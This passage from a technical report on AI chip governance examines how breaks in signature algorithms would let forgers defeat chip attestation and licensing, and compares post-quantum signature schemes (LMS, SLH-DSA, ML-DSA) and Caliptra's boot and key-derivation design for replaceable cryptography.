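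For that reason CIRG also recommends systems in which operators can replace an individual scheme quickly, and asks NIST to standardise more schemes built on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient. A verifier usually can't get exported chips replaced early, so a single upgrade from ECDSA to a fixed post-quantum algorithm would leave the verifier with the same problem it has today.

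The next break may also come without public warning. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to report their discoveries, but they say American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the undisclosed weaknesses and kept quiet to exploit them. Only people with access to classified information can answer that. A government that holds exported chips would have the same motive to hide an attack on their signatures. Verifier operators might therefore have to abandon an algorithm on indirect evidence, much as engineers are now deciding what to do about 256-bit curves without having seen an attack.

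## What fails first when a signature algorithm breaks?

If someone breaks ECDSA, every ECDSA key becomes vulnerable, but some keys are far more valuable to an attacker than others. A chip's own key identifies only that chip, while the certificates of all a manufacturer's chips depend on its root key. The table covers the five kinds of key a governance scheme may rely on. It assumes that a forger has recovered the private key or can otherwise produce its signatures.

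| Key | What a forger gains | Chips affected by one recovered key | Changeable after manufacture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's root certificate key | Certificates for chips that don't exist | Every product line under that root, plus any number of invented chips | Verifiers can replace the root, but every chip then needs a new certificate |
| Firmware-signing key | Modified firmware that real chips will run | Every chip that accepts the key, often a whole product line | Only if the chip has spare keys; a new algorithm needs support in boot memory |
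| One chip's attestation key | Answers to any challenge in that chip's name | One | The fused identity key, no; keys made by firmware, yes |
| Licence-signing key | Unlimited licences | Every chip that accepts the key, or one batch if batches have separate keys | Yes if the public key is in firmware, no if it is hardwired |
| Reference-value key | Approval of modified firmware by verifiers | Every chip of that product, at verifiers that receive the forged file | Yes, in the verifier's software |

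### What a forger can do with each key

NVIDIA describes four levels of keys for the TPMs in its switch trays. The Identity Root CA (certificate authority) certifies an intermediate authority for TPMs, which certifies an authority for each manufacturing facility, which certifies each device's attestation key. A forger with the root key could generate a key pair on a laptop, issue a full chain of certificates stating that it belongs to a genuine device, and sign whatever measurements the verifier would accept, without owning a chip.

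A facility's key would also let a forger certify any number of invented devices, but NVIDIA could revoke that facility's certificate and keep the others. No higher authority can revoke the root, so each verifier has to remove it from its own list of trust anchors. That is an ordinary software change, but it leaves every genuine chip with a certificate chain that ends in a root verifiers no longer accept. A regulator couldn't load its own certificates onto the switches, because NVIDIA supports only its own attestation certificates on their external roots of trust. The regulator could keep new certificates in a separate file, but they would certify device keys that use the same broken algorithm.

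A forger who recovers a single chip's key can do much less, because that key doesn't let them impersonate other chips. On an H100, the fused identity key would be more useful than the attestation key because it doesn't change with the firmware and can certify new attestation keys.

A forger with the firmware-signing key can control real chips, but can't automatically deceive a remote verifier. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification describes an open root of trust whose unchangeable boot program hashes the first firmware stage and puts the hash in a certificate, where the verifier would notice a change. To get past the verifier, the forger also needs the chip's attestation key or the key that signs the reference values.

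Forged firmware is more dangerous where the chip itself enforces the rule. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a form of offline licensing that manufacturers could add to existing chips through a firmware update. Each licence allows a specific chip to run for a set number of clock cycles. In Petrie's example this is 10^15, or about a week at 1.7 gigahertz. The firmware contains both the code that counts the cycles and the regulator's public key, so a forger could remove the check or substitute their own key. Rollback protection wouldn't stop this, because a forger can give the modified firmware any version number.

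A forger with the licence-signing key can issue licences without changing the firmware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a later design with thousands of small "security blocks" in each chip, each of which disables some essential operation unless it has a recent licence. The regulator's public key is hardwired into the blocks, so nobody can tamper with it or update it. The number of blocks makes physical attacks much harder, since an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. But if all the blocks check licences with the same public key, a forger who recovers the matching private key can satisfy every one. Petrie therefore suggests using different algorithms in different blocks, and no cryptography at all in some.

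NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a certificate chain for reference values with three levels: a root authority, an authority for each product, and a signer for that product's files. Each file gives the web address and hash of the certificate used to check it. A forger could point to their own certificate, so the verifier has to follow the chain up to a root it already trusts. If the forger can also fake that chain, the verifier will accept the hashes of modified firmware as genuine. This is probably the easiest failure to contain, because the forger still has to get the false file to the verifier, and an inspectorate could keep copies of the genuine values from before the break.

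### Why the root key is the most valuable target

The number of keys an attacker needs matters most when each one takes a long time to recover. On the superconducting machine in Google's estimate, recovering one P-384 key would take a little over an hour, so recovering the keys of 100,000 GPUs one after another would take about 13 years. On a slower machine that needed a month per key, recovering them all would take more than 8,000 years. If the root key also uses P-384, either machine could recover it as quickly as a single chip's key.

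Cloudflare (2026) expects the first quantum computers able to break keys to be scarce and expensive, so attackers would start with long-lived, valuable keys, such as those behind root certificates and signed software. It cites an estimate by the company Oratomic that a neutral-atom machine could break P-256 with only 10,000 physical qubits. Valsorda (2026), in *A Cryptography Engineer’s Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, notes that a neutral-atom machine would take longer to break a key than a superconducting one, but that "even a single broken key per month can be catastrophic". An attacker who spent a month breaking the root key for AI chip attestation could then forge identities for a whole fleet of chips that don't exist.

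Verifiers can make the root less valuable to an attacker by keeping a register of genuine chips and their public keys. A certificate for an invented chip would then fail even if its signatures were valid, and the attacker would have to recover the keys of registered chips one at a time. CHIPS Alliance suggests a similar list for a different purpose, so that owners can track which device certificates they still accept. The register has to date from before the break, and the verifier has to protect it without relying on the broken signature algorithm. It helps less as attacks get faster: at an hour per key, a smuggler could recover the keys of 1,000 registered chips in about six weeks.

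An attacker who wanted to stay hidden might prefer to attack individual chips anyway. The manufacturer can detect a forged certificate by checking its records and finding no record of issuing it. If the attacker instead recovers a real chip's key, all the certificates are genuine. The verifier might notice one chip apparently answering from two places, but only if the chip's holder let the real chip answer as well.

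If the break is a fast algorithm that runs on ordinary computers, computing 100,000 keys may take little more work than computing one. The distinction between the root key and the other keys would then no longer be useful.

### An update has to arrive before the break

Replacing an algorithm in a deployed chip usually means installing new firmware, which the chip checks with the old algorithm. As an example, take a chip that checks firmware with RSA and signs attestations with ECDSA, and suppose that its manufacturer wants it to attest with ML-DSA instead:

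1. The manufacturer writes firmware that includes ML-DSA and signs it with RSA.
2. The chip verifies the RSA signature and installs the firmware.
3. The new firmware generates an ML-DSA key pair, and the chip signs the new public key with its old ECDSA key.
4. The verifier checks the ECDSA signature and records the ML-DSA key as belonging to that chip.

If someone breaks RSA before step 2, they can supply malicious firmware that passes the same check. If someone breaks ECDSA before step 4, they can register a key generated on a laptop as a genuine chip's new key. The update therefore has two deadlines, and for this chip the ECDSA deadline may well come first, since a quantum computer would probably break P-384 before 3,000-bit RSA. A manufacturer that monitored only the security of its firmware signatures could deliver every update safely and still have no trustworthy way to register the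 new keys.

A draft from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, describes the firmware half of this problem. Devices need updates to receive new algorithms, but if they check those updates with RSA or ECDSA, an attacker with a quantum computer could forge malicious ones. Housley's *RFC 9708*, an internet standard for hash-based signatures, gives the usual answer, which is to protect software updates with post-quantum signatures before the other algorithms need replacing. That works if designers have already built a way to check such signatures into the chip's boot memory.

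Many devices already in use have no such provision. D'Onghia and Lioy (2026), in *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing*, consider firmware especially exposed because it stays in use for a long time and is hard to update. *Mapping Quantum Threats* (2025) adds that on many systems the root keys in firmware and hardware are difficult or impossible to replace. Even a timely update may leave the old RSA check in boot memory, in which case anyone who later breaks RSA can replace the manufacturer's new firmware with a forged version.

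Even if the manufacturer releases the update in time, a hostile holder can leave it uninstalled, keep the chips offline until the old algorithm fails, and then load whatever they like. Petrie's 2024 design addresses a milder case, where the holder runs old but genuine firmware that has no licensing check. The owner raises the chip's rollback counter, and the chip reports the new value in an attestation. But if the attestation algorithm has failed, the holder can forge that report too, so the verifier needs to receive the genuine report before the break and store it where the holder can't alter it.

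An attack may stay secret, so the official schedule gives only the latest date for that deadline. NIST's transition report of October 2026 deprecates ECDSA after 2030 and disallows it after 2035, according to *Zirah* (2026), a paper on a post-quantum signing device, and NIST has since promised an earlier timetable. A manufacturer could also set a technical limit. Caliptra's threat model treats any algorithm with less than 128 bits of security as providing none, so a chip designer who followed it would stop using an algorithm well before anyone could forge a signature in practice.

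Valsorda doubts that hardware attestation will move to post-quantum cryptography in time. In April 2026, Valsorda had heard of no progress on post-quantum keys or roots for Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect programs from the machine's operator and use attestation to prove it, and expected to treat such systems as barely more than an extra layer of defence because hardware changes so slowly. Caliptra's current specification does include post-quantum keys, so this doubt doesn't apply to every new design. It applies more to older chips, because a new specification can't change their boot memory.

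### A broken algorithm is different from a stolen key

A thief who steals one chip's private key can forge that chip's attestations, much as an attacker who broke the algorithm could, but the other chips are still secure. The manufacturer can revoke that chip's certificate, and verifiers can keep using the same algorithm. Caliptra handles stolen firmware keys in a similar way. The manufacturer burns hashes of its keys into the fuses, and if a thief steals one of those keys, the manufacturer revokes it and signs with the next.

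Most precautions for licence keys are also aimed at theft. Petrie recommends keeping the keys in tamper-resistant signing devices, using a different key for each batch of chips, and requiring several regulators to sign each licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) names licence forgery as a major risk and calls for secure key management and verifiable licences. An attacker who can compute private keys from public ones doesn't need to steal them. If three regulators must sign, the attacker has to compute three keys. Separate keys for 20 batches would raise the work twentyfold, which is a serious obstacle if each key takes a month to compute but a minor one if it takes an hour.

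Caliptra has another defence, but it protects only against theft of a chip's original secret. When a chip arrives, its owner can burn up to two 16-byte blocks of fresh random data into its fuses. The chip combines this data with the original secret to make a new identity key, which a thief who copied the secret at the factory can't derive. But if the chip signs only with ECDSA, someone who has broken ECDSA can compute the new private key from the public key in its certificate, without the random data.

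Revocation can fail as well. A verifier learns which certificates have been revoked from a signed list or a signed online reply. If the authority signs these with the broken algorithm, a forger who controls the connection can tell the verifier that a revoked certificate is still good.

Spare keys help somewhat against a quantum computer. Caliptra's firmware images contain only hashes of the spare public keys until the manufacturer uses them, and an attacker can't start computing a private key without the public one. An unused spare could therefore sign one more trustworthy update. But releasing that update would expose the spare's public key, and the chip would keep accepting the old key until it was revoked.

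Researchers have physically extracted attestation keys from chips, and changing the algorithm doesn't prevent this because an attacker can also open the hardware that stores the new key. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies resistance to attacks by states with physical access as the main thing commercial attestation still lacks for governance.

The Flame malware, discovered in 2012, shows that attackers can forge a signature without recovering the key. Microsoft (2012) found that one of Flame's files had a valid signature that chained up to a Microsoft root. A signature covers only a certificate's hash, so a signature on one certificate is also valid for any other with the same hash. The attackers exploited collisions in the old hash function MD5 to make a certificate that let Flame pass as a Windows update. Microsoft invalidated all certificates from the authorities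 involved, and its patch also set up a separate authentication chain, according to eWeek's *Flame Malware's Forged Certificate Suggests Nation-State Effort*. Microsoft could repair the damage this way because it still had other signatures that its customers' computers could trust.

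## Which post-quantum signatures suit a chip?

An AI chip uses signatures in two ways, and each needs a different kind of scheme. When the chip boots, it verifies the manufacturer's signature on its firmware. The manufacturer signs firmware on its own equipment, perhaps a few dozen times in a product's life, so signing can be slow. But if the verification code is in boot memory, the scheme has to stay secure for as long as the chip runs. When the chip attests, it does the signing itself, possibly every minute for years, on a small processor and with a private key that the chip's holder may want to steal. Signing therefore has to be quick and hard to get wrong, but a firmware update can often replace the signing code.

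On 2 December the NSA warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*). A chip whose boot memory can check only RSA signatures would be an example.

### How a hash-based signature works

LMS and XMSS, the two simplest standardised hash-based schemes, are built from keys that can each sign only one message. Suppose the signer wants to sign a number from 0 to 15. The signer picks a random secret x, hashes it 15 times in a row, and publishes the result y. To sign 9, the signer reveals x hashed 9 times. The verifier hashes that value 6 more times and checks that the result is y.

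Anyone who sees this signature can hash the revealed value once more to get a valid signature on 10, though nobody can go backwards to 8. The signer prevents this forgery by also signing a checksum, which is the sum of 15 minus each message digit. Raising any digit of the message lowers the checksum, so a forger would have to run at least one of the checksum's chains backwards.

The version of LMS that the NSA recommends hashes a message to 192 bits, which a common configuration splits into 48 digits of 4 bits each. The checksum adds 3 more digits. A one-time signature reveals one 24-byte value for each of the 51 digits, so it takes 1,224 bytes plus some bookkeeping data.

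Each one-time key can sign only one message, so the signer makes many and uses their public keys as the leaves of a Merkle tree. The signer hashes the leaves in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains at the top, which is the long-term public key. A tree of height h has 2^h leaves. Each signature contains the leaf's number, the one-time signature, and the h neighbouring hashes that the verifier needs to compute the top hash from the leaf. The signature is valid if the computed hash matches the known public key.

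Using a leaf twice destroys its security. If one signature reveals a chain at position 9 and another reveals the same chain at position 4, a forger can sign any digit from 4 upwards with that chain. The forger then tries random variations of a malicious message until they can sign every digit, including those of the checksum. By a rough calculation, this takes trillions of tries, which one GPU can make within hours.

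### A budget of one-time keys

A tree of height 20 has 1,048,576 leaves and can sign that many messages. A chip that attests once a minute would use up the key in about 728 days, well before the chip wore out. If it attests once an hour, the key would last about 120 years, longer than any chip.

A taller tree lasts longer but takes more work to create, because the chip must compute every leaf before it knows its public key. With 51 chains of 15 hashes per leaf, a tree of height 20 needs about 800 million hashes, which would take 13 minutes on a small hash engine that computed a million hashes a second. A tree of height 25 would last 64 years at one signature a minute, but creating it would add 7 hours to the production of each chip with the same engine.

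These figures also hold only if nobody but the verifier requests signatures. A hostile holder could send the chip ten challenges a second and use up a tree of height 20 in about 29 hours. The chip could then no longer attest, and the holder could blame ordinary wear. The chip could limit how often it signs, but it would need a clock or counter that the holder couldn't reset.

### What a reset or a restored backup does

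The chip must keep a counter of the next unused leaf and save the new value before it releases a signature. If it releases the signature first and loses power before saving the counter, it will use the same leaf again after it restarts. Restoring a backup has the same effect because it brings back an old counter.

On a governed chip, the holder might reuse a leaf deliberately. If the counter is in ordinary flash memory, the holder can copy the memory, request a signature, restore the copy, and request another signature with a different nonce. Both signatures use the same leaf, which lets the holder forge a third. A verifier that recorded leaf numbers wouldn't necessarily detect the reuse, since the holder could produce both signatures in private with a leaf the verifier had never seen.

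A counter built from fuses can't be rolled back, but using one fuse per leaf would take about a million fuses, too many for a chip. The chip could instead burn one fuse for every block of 4,096 leaves and skip to the next block after each reset. That takes only 256 fuses, but 256 resets would exhaust the key, so a chip that restarted daily would run out in under nine months.

The counter is much easier to manage when the manufacturer signs. The IETF draft *Adapting Constrained Devices for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Reddy, 2026) points out that firmware updates already have version numbers, which may help the signer keep track of used keys. Firmware releases are few, so a tree of height 10, which provides 1,024 signatures, would probably be enough. A mistake would be far more damaging, though, because reusing one leaf could let a forger sign firmware for every chip that accepts the key. A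 manufacturer can avoid restoring backups by generating several keys in separate signing devices and putting the hash of each key in the chip.

### ML-DSA

ML-DSA doesn't need a counter. Its public key is built from a table of polynomials A and t = As₁ + s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are secret lists of polynomials with small coefficients. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024) defines signing in roughly these steps:

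1. Pick a fresh secret list y with moderately small coefficients, compute Ay, and round it.
2. Hash the rounded result together with the message, and turn the hash into a polynomial c whose coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1.
3. Compute z = y + cs₁.
4. If any coefficient of z is too large, or another check fails, throw everything away and start again with a new y.
5. Otherwise, output z, the hash, and a short hint that helps the verifier with rounding.

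The verifier computes Az − ct. Substituting for z and t gives Ay + cAs₁ − cAs₁ − cs₂, which is Ay − cs₂. Since cs₂ is small, rounding with the hint gives the same result as in step 1, so the verifier can recompute the hash and compare. (The real public key also drops the low bits of t to save space, and the hint corrects for that too.)

Starting again in step 4 protects the private key. Without it, z would be slightly biased toward s₁, and an attacker who collected enough signatures could work out s₁. In ML-DSA-87, the largest version, the coefficients of y run up to about 524,000, while those of cs₁ never exceed 120. If the signer discards any z with a coefficient within 120 of the edge of y's range, the remaining values are equally likely whatever s₁ is.

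The signer must not use the same y for two messages, or ML-DSA could suffer from the same problem as LMS. By default, it derives y from a stored secret, fresh randomness and a hash of the message, so different messages get different values of y even if the random number generator fails or someone restores the chip's memory from a copy. NIST also allows a version without the fresh randomness, but advises against it on devices exposed to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from physical effects such as power use. A chip in a hostile holder's laboratory is exposed to these attacks.

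Repeated attempts make the signing time unpredictable. Reddy puts the chance that a single ML-DSA-87 attempt succeeds at 26%, so signing takes 3.9 attempts on average, and 1% of signatures need more than 16. This could make a location check based on response time less accurate. If each attempt took a millisecond, every extra one would make the chip seem up to 150 kilometres farther away. The verifier could send 16 challenges and keep the fastest answer, which gives a 99% chance that at least one signature succeeded on the first attempt. Alternatively, the chip could sign a record of the exchange after the timed part is over.

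Signing also takes memory. For ML-DSA-87, A alone fills 57,344 bytes, and Reddy calculates that a straightforward implementation needs at least 79 kilobytes. A GPU has tens of gigabytes, but its root of trust runs in a small, separate memory. The chip can cut the requirement to a small fraction by generating A in pieces as needed, though it may then have to compute y twice. To keep the private key, the chip only has to store a 32-byte seed, from which it can regenerate the whole key.

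### SLH-DSA and FN-DSA

SLH-DSA is a hash-based scheme that needs no counter because it has so many keys that the signer can choose among them almost at random. According to NIST's *Stateless Hash-Based Digital Signature Standard*, a key pair contains between 2^63 and 2^68 small keys, depending on the version, and each can safely sign a few messages rather than only one. A hash of the message selects the key. A single tree containing all these keys would be too large to store, so the scheme uses layers of small trees, with keys in each tree signing the roots of trees in the layer below. The signer generates only the trees along the path it needs. One key pair can sign 2^64 messages, more than a chip would ever need.

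Signing is slow, however, and signatures are large. The smallest signatures in the 2024 standard are 7,856 bytes. Producing one takes 2.2 million hashes, or about 0.2 seconds on a 3.1 GHz server processor, by NIST's figures. The hypothetical engine that computes a million hashes a second would need a little over 2 seconds.

*Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets for Limited Signature Use Cases* (Moody and Dang, 2026) proposes six smaller versions of SLH-DSA for signing firmware, software and certificates. Each key could sign at most 2^24 messages, which would last a chip about 32 years at one signature a minute. However, the draft doesn't approve these versions for general use, and it makes users responsible for staying within the limit.

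FN-DSA is NIST's other lattice signature, based on a submission called Falcon. The signer hashes the message to a point and uses the private key to find a lattice point close to it. Its keys and signatures are shorter than ML-DSA's, which would suit certificates. However, current specifications use floating-point arithmetic, which ML-DSA's standard forbids. Floating-point arithmetic rounds its results and is hard to implement safely on a small security processor.

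FN-DSA also isn't a finished standard. Perlner's *FIPS 206 Status Update* described the draft in 2025 as basically written and awaiting approval. In May 2026, *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure*, by Massimo, Kampanakis and colleagues, still described the standard as forthcoming, and wolfSSL's *wolfCrypt Now Supports Native Falcon anticipating FN-DSA Standardization* says NIST had not yet published a first public draft. A designer choosing what to put in a chip's boot memory now can't rely on FN-DSA.

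### Sizes, speed and hardware

The table compares the schemes with ECDSA P-384, which NVIDIA's switch components use today. The ML-DSA and SLH-DSA sizes come from the final NIST standards, since some older descriptions give figures from earlier drafts. The LMS and XMSS sizes come from Reddy, and most of the hash counts are rough calculations from each scheme's parameters.

| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Work to sign | Work to verify | Main hardware | Depends on |
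|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-384 | 96 | 96 | One curve multiplication | Two curve multiplications | Large-number arithmetic | Elliptic-curve discrete logarithms |
| LMS, height 15 | 48 | 1,620 | About 400 hashes, plus tree upkeep | About 400 hashes | Hash engine; a secure counter to sign | Hash function |
| XMSS, height 10 | 48 | 1,492 | Somewhat more than LMS | Somewhat more than LMS | Same as LMS | Hash function |
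| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | 2.2 million hashes | About 2,000 hashes | Hash engine | Hash function |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 64 | 29,792 | About 3 million hashes | About 4,500 hashes | Hash engine | Hash function |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 4.4 attempts on average | One pass | Polynomial arithmetic, hash engine, memory | Structured lattices |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | 3.9 attempts on average | One pass | Same, with more memory | Structured lattices |
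| FN-DSA | Not final | Not final | Needs floating point | One pass | Same, plus floating point | Structured lattices |

LMS signatures grow by 24 bytes for each extra level of the tree, so height 20 would take 1,740 bytes.

The larger sizes add up in attestation because the verifier needs a whole certificate chain. The keys and signatures in a five-certificate chain, plus the signature on the report, total about 1 kilobyte with ECDSA and about 41 kilobytes with ML-DSA-87. The verifier can store the certificates after the first check, so each later report adds only a 4.6-kilobyte signature. A data centre's network should handle this easily, but protocols and buffers designed for ECDSA may need changes.

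Checking signatures takes the verifier negligible computing power. *Accelerated Quantum Supercomputing and Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Doroz, NVIDIA, 2025) reports that a single GPU can check 3.5 million ML-DSA-87 signatures a second in large batches. Checking 100,000 chips once a minute, with six signatures each, requires only 10,000 checks a second. The same GPU can make 570,000 signatures a second, but it does so by running thousands of cores in parallel, so this figure is a poor guide to the speed of the small processor that signs attestations.

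Silicon area is harder to compare because few figures are public. A hash-based verifier needs little beyond the hash engine that a chip already uses to measure its firmware, whereas fast ML-DSA needs hardware for multiplying polynomials and more working memory. Both evidently fit in a commercial root of trust. Caliptra, a CHIPS Alliance root-of-trust project with NVIDIA among its founding members, supported LMS for firmware in version 1.0 and added ML-DSA-87 and post-quantum signing of measurements in version 2.0.

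### What the NSA prescribes

The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0), the NSA's list of approved algorithms for US national-security systems, separates firmware from other uses in much the same way. It allows only ML-DSA-87 for general signatures. NSA guidance also approves LMS and XMSS for firmware and software, and recommends LMS with the 192-bit hash.

*New FAQ for CNSA 2.0* (Stern, 2024) clarified on the NSA's behalf that ML-DSA-87 may also sign firmware. LMS and XMSS are preferred partly because NIST approved them in 2020, four years before ML-DSA, so manufacturers could get tested implementations sooner. Firmware also needed protection early, and it needs few enough signatures that the signer can manage the counter LMS and XMSS require.

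For reasons that are less clear, the NSA also excludes SLH-DSA and the multi-tree versions of LMS and XMSS, in which one tree signs the tops of others to provide many more signatures. Entrust's *NSA Announces Update to Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0* (2024) notes that the agency gave no reason for excluding the multi-tree versions. Their exclusion makes LMS less suitable for attestation, since two layers of height 20 would allow about a trillion signatures, though they would still need a counter.

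Stern (2026) wrote in slides from March, before Anthropic's lattice results, that the NSA didn't expect major revisions to the list during the transition. The agency responded to those results in December by urging operators to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption and to make algorithms easier to replace (Otto, 2026).

### The choice after November 2026

The new attack on structured lattices strengthens the case for checking firmware with a hash-based signature. Even in October, Reddy wrote that cryptographers were more confident in hash-based signatures than in the problem behind ML-DSA. A chip depends on hash functions whatever signature it uses, because every scheme in the table hashes the message and the attestation consists of hashes. A hash-based trust anchor therefore adds almost no new security assumption, while an ML-DSA anchor adds one that looks weaker than it did a year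 ago. If ML-DSA failed, a chip with a hash-based anchor could still verify a firmware update containing a replacement algorithm.

SLH-DSA seems the better hash-based anchor for a manufacturer that is free to choose. It removes the risk that a signing device reuses a leaf, and a signature of 8 or even 30 kilobytes is tiny beside a GPU's firmware. Verification takes a few thousand hashes, which would add only milliseconds to a boot, though Reddy describes it as comparatively slow. A manufacturer that sells to US national-security customers would need LMS, XMSS or ML-DSA-87 instead. LMS is a good option if the manufacturer can manage the counter reliably.

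ML-DSA remains the practical choice for attestation. Nobody has a workable attack on it, it signs quickly, and a hostile holder can't break it by resetting a counter. CIRG recommends the highest security level that each application can support, which here means ML-DSA-87. Its keys and signatures are roughly twice the size of ML-DSA-44's, a minor burden for a data-centre chip. Ryan thinks the new results call for reassessing the strength of all the lattice standards, and expects this to take weeks or months. NIST's statement of confidence came only three days after Anthropic published the results, so it is probably not final.

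NIST has no signature standard based on unstructured lattices, so SLH-DSA is the main alternative for a chip that has to sign without lattices or a counter. At 2 seconds per signature, attesting once a minute would occupy the hypothetical hash engine about 4% of the time. This is inconvenient but feasible, and a chip that attested only once an hour could use SLH-DSA for everything.

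## How can a chip be built so that its algorithms can be replaced?

Checking firmware with a hash-based signature and attesting with ML-DSA looks like a good choice today, but a chip designer has to plan for either algorithm failing within ten years. If one fails, whether the manufacturer can repair the chip depends mostly on whether the designer put that algorithm in firmware or in the circuits and read-only memory (ROM).

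The table classifies the cryptography in Caliptra, the open root of trust for data-centre chips, based on CHIPS Alliance's published fuse map and boot procedure.

| Where it is | When it can change | What Caliptra keeps there |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits and ROM | Never | Checks of ECDSA P-384, LMS and ML-DSA-87 signatures; SHA-384; key derivation; signing of the first certificates with ECDSA and ML-DSA |
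| Fuses set at the factory | Never again | The chip's unique secret; a hash of the manufacturer's key lists; serial number and certificate details |
| Fuses set later | Once per fuse | Revoked keys; minimum firmware version; hash of the owner's keys; the owner's random data |
| Firmware | With any accepted update | Attestation protocols; reports of measurements; checks on firmware for the rest of the chip |

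An algorithm in the top row is easy to overlook. For example, Caliptra lets engineers unlock a finished chip for debugging if they present both an ECDSA and an ML-DSA-87 signature, with no LMS option. Even a chip that checks its firmware with LMS therefore relies on ML-DSA to protect debug access once ECDSA has failed. Caliptra erases its secrets before debugging starts, so a forger couldn't steal the chip's identity this way. But debug access to the rest of the chip might let them switch off a rule that the chip enforces.

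### Which AI chips contain Caliptra

Caliptra is a design that manufacturers can build into a larger chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project and form the committee that must approve major technical decisions by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance. The consortium controls the ROM code and intends manufacturers to use it unchanged. A company that wanted another algorithm in its boot code would have to persuade the others or build its own variant.

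The project lists GPUs among the chips Caliptra is designed for, but its specifications and 2025 overview don't name any AI accelerator that contains it. Although NVIDIA is involved in the project, its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs start from the company's own FSP. It is unclear which accelerators on the market use Caliptra, if any. Caliptra is still the best worked example because anyone can read its boot code, whereas outsiders had to reconstruct much of NVIDIA's attestation process.

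### The boot check in versions 2.0 and 2.1

A Caliptra firmware package contains two lists of hashes of the manufacturer's public keys. One list covers four ECDSA keys. The other covers either 32 LMS keys or four ML-DSA keys, depending on which scheme the manufacturer chose. The package also contains the one key from each list that is in use, the signatures, and a short header. According to CHIPS Alliance, the ROM checks the package roughly as follows:

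1. It hashes the two lists together and compares the result with the 384-bit hash in the fuses.
2. It hashes each key in use and compares the result with the matching entry in its list.
3. It reads the revocation fuses and stops if the manufacturer has revoked either key.
4. It verifies the ECDSA signature on the header, then the LMS or ML-DSA signature. Both must be valid.
5. It verifies a second pair of signatures on the header, made with the owner's keys.
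6. It checks the table of contents against a hash in the header, and each piece of firmware against a hash in the table of contents.
7. It compares the firmware's security version number with a counter in the fuses and refuses anything lower.

The ROM needs only four signature checks however large the firmware is, because the signed header leads to everything else through hashes.

CHIPS Alliance's record of the changes shows that version 1.0 was weaker in two ways. One of its fuse settings made the ROM check only ECDSA, so a chip with that setting has no post-quantum protection at boot. Version 2.0 removed the option, and every package now pairs ECDSA with LMS or ML-DSA. Version 1.0 packages also contained all 36 public keys in full, which left the spare ECDSA keys exposed to quantum attack. Newer packages protect the spare keys by hashing them.

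The choice between LMS and ML-DSA is probably fixed at the factory. The fuse that selects the scheme can be set later, but the factory has already fused a hash of the two lists, and that hash covers either LMS keys or ML-DSA keys. Changing only the selection would make step 1 fail. The fuse map, which CHIPS Alliance marks as not fully updated for version 2.0, shows room for only one such hash. A manufacturer that picked ML-DSA before Anthropic published its lattice results probably can't switch those chips to LMS.

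The owner's signatures might be useful for governance. Caliptra defines the owner as whoever operates the chip, but the owner's key hash is a fuse setting, so an exporter could burn in a regulator's key hash before shipping. The chip would then accept only firmware signed by both the manufacturer and the regulator.

### Rollback protection

New firmware can add a better algorithm, but the old firmware still has valid signatures. Without further protection, the chip's holder could reinstall the old firmware and attest with the old algorithm again. The security version number prevents this. Unlike an ordinary version number, it goes up only when a release fixes something serious enough that nobody should run the older releases again.

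Each Caliptra counter must be able to reach at least 64, and the fuse map sets aside 128 bits for the main one. At one increase every three months, 64 steps would last 16 years. CHIPS Alliance expects manufacturers to use the steps sparingly.

Installing new firmware doesn't raise the counter. Someone has to burn the fuse separately, which lets data-centre operators return to the previous release if the new one causes trouble. A hostile holder could install the update and never burn the fuse. Another fuse turns rollback protection off completely, for manufacturers who prefer to manage versions elsewhere, and it too can be set after manufacture. The specification requires chips to control who may burn fuses in the field but leaves the method to the manufacturer.

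The verifier can at least see what the holder has done. Caliptra's certificate for the first firmware stage contains the firmware's security version, the value of the fuse counter, and a hash that covers the setting for disabling rollback protection. A verifier could refuse any chip whose counter is below a required value. Caliptra can also replace its main firmware without restarting, and it keeps a running hash of every version it has run since it was switched on. If a holder ran old firmware for a month and updated just before an inspection, the verifier could detect this from the running hash, unless the holder had also restarted the chip.

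### From one secret to many keys

DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) is a method for deriving all of a chip's keys from a single secret. It uses a key derivation function (KDF), which computes a new secret from an existing secret and some other input. The same inputs always give the same output, and someone who sees the output can't compute the original secret or what the function would produce from any other input. A KDF is usually built from a hash function.

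Google's *Open Profile for DICE* defines the main step as C = KDF(U, H(code, settings, authority, mode, hidden inputs)). KDF is a key derivation function, H is a hash function, U is the unique secret in the fuses, "authority" means the keys the chip trusts to sign firmware, and C is the secret the chip passes to the next program. Changing any of these inputs changes C and all the keys the program makes from it.

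Caliptra applies the idea in layers:

1. The hardware decrypts U from the fuses into a vault that software can't read.
2. The ROM computes S₀ = KDF(U, "idevid_cdi") and erases U.
3. From S₀ it makes two permanent identity keys. KDF(S₀, "idevid_ecc_key") is the seed for an ECDSA key, and KDF(S₀, "idevid_mldsa_key") is the seed for an ML-DSA key.
4. It mixes S₀ with the owner's random data to get S₁, makes another ECDSA key and another ML-DSA key from S₁, and certifies them with the identity keys. It then erases the private identity keys.
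5. After the boot check, it mixes S₁ with a hash of the first firmware stage and the boot settings to get S₂. It makes and certifies two more keys in the same way.
6. The first firmware stage does the same for the main firmware. It hands over the new secret S₃ but keeps S₂ to itself.

A flaw in the main firmware can therefore expose S₃, but not the secrets above it. CHIPS Alliance's main specification describes each certificate as having both an ECDSA and an ML-DSA signature, but its ROM specification describes separate certificates for the two schemes. The ROM specification is probably the better guide because it gives the exact steps.

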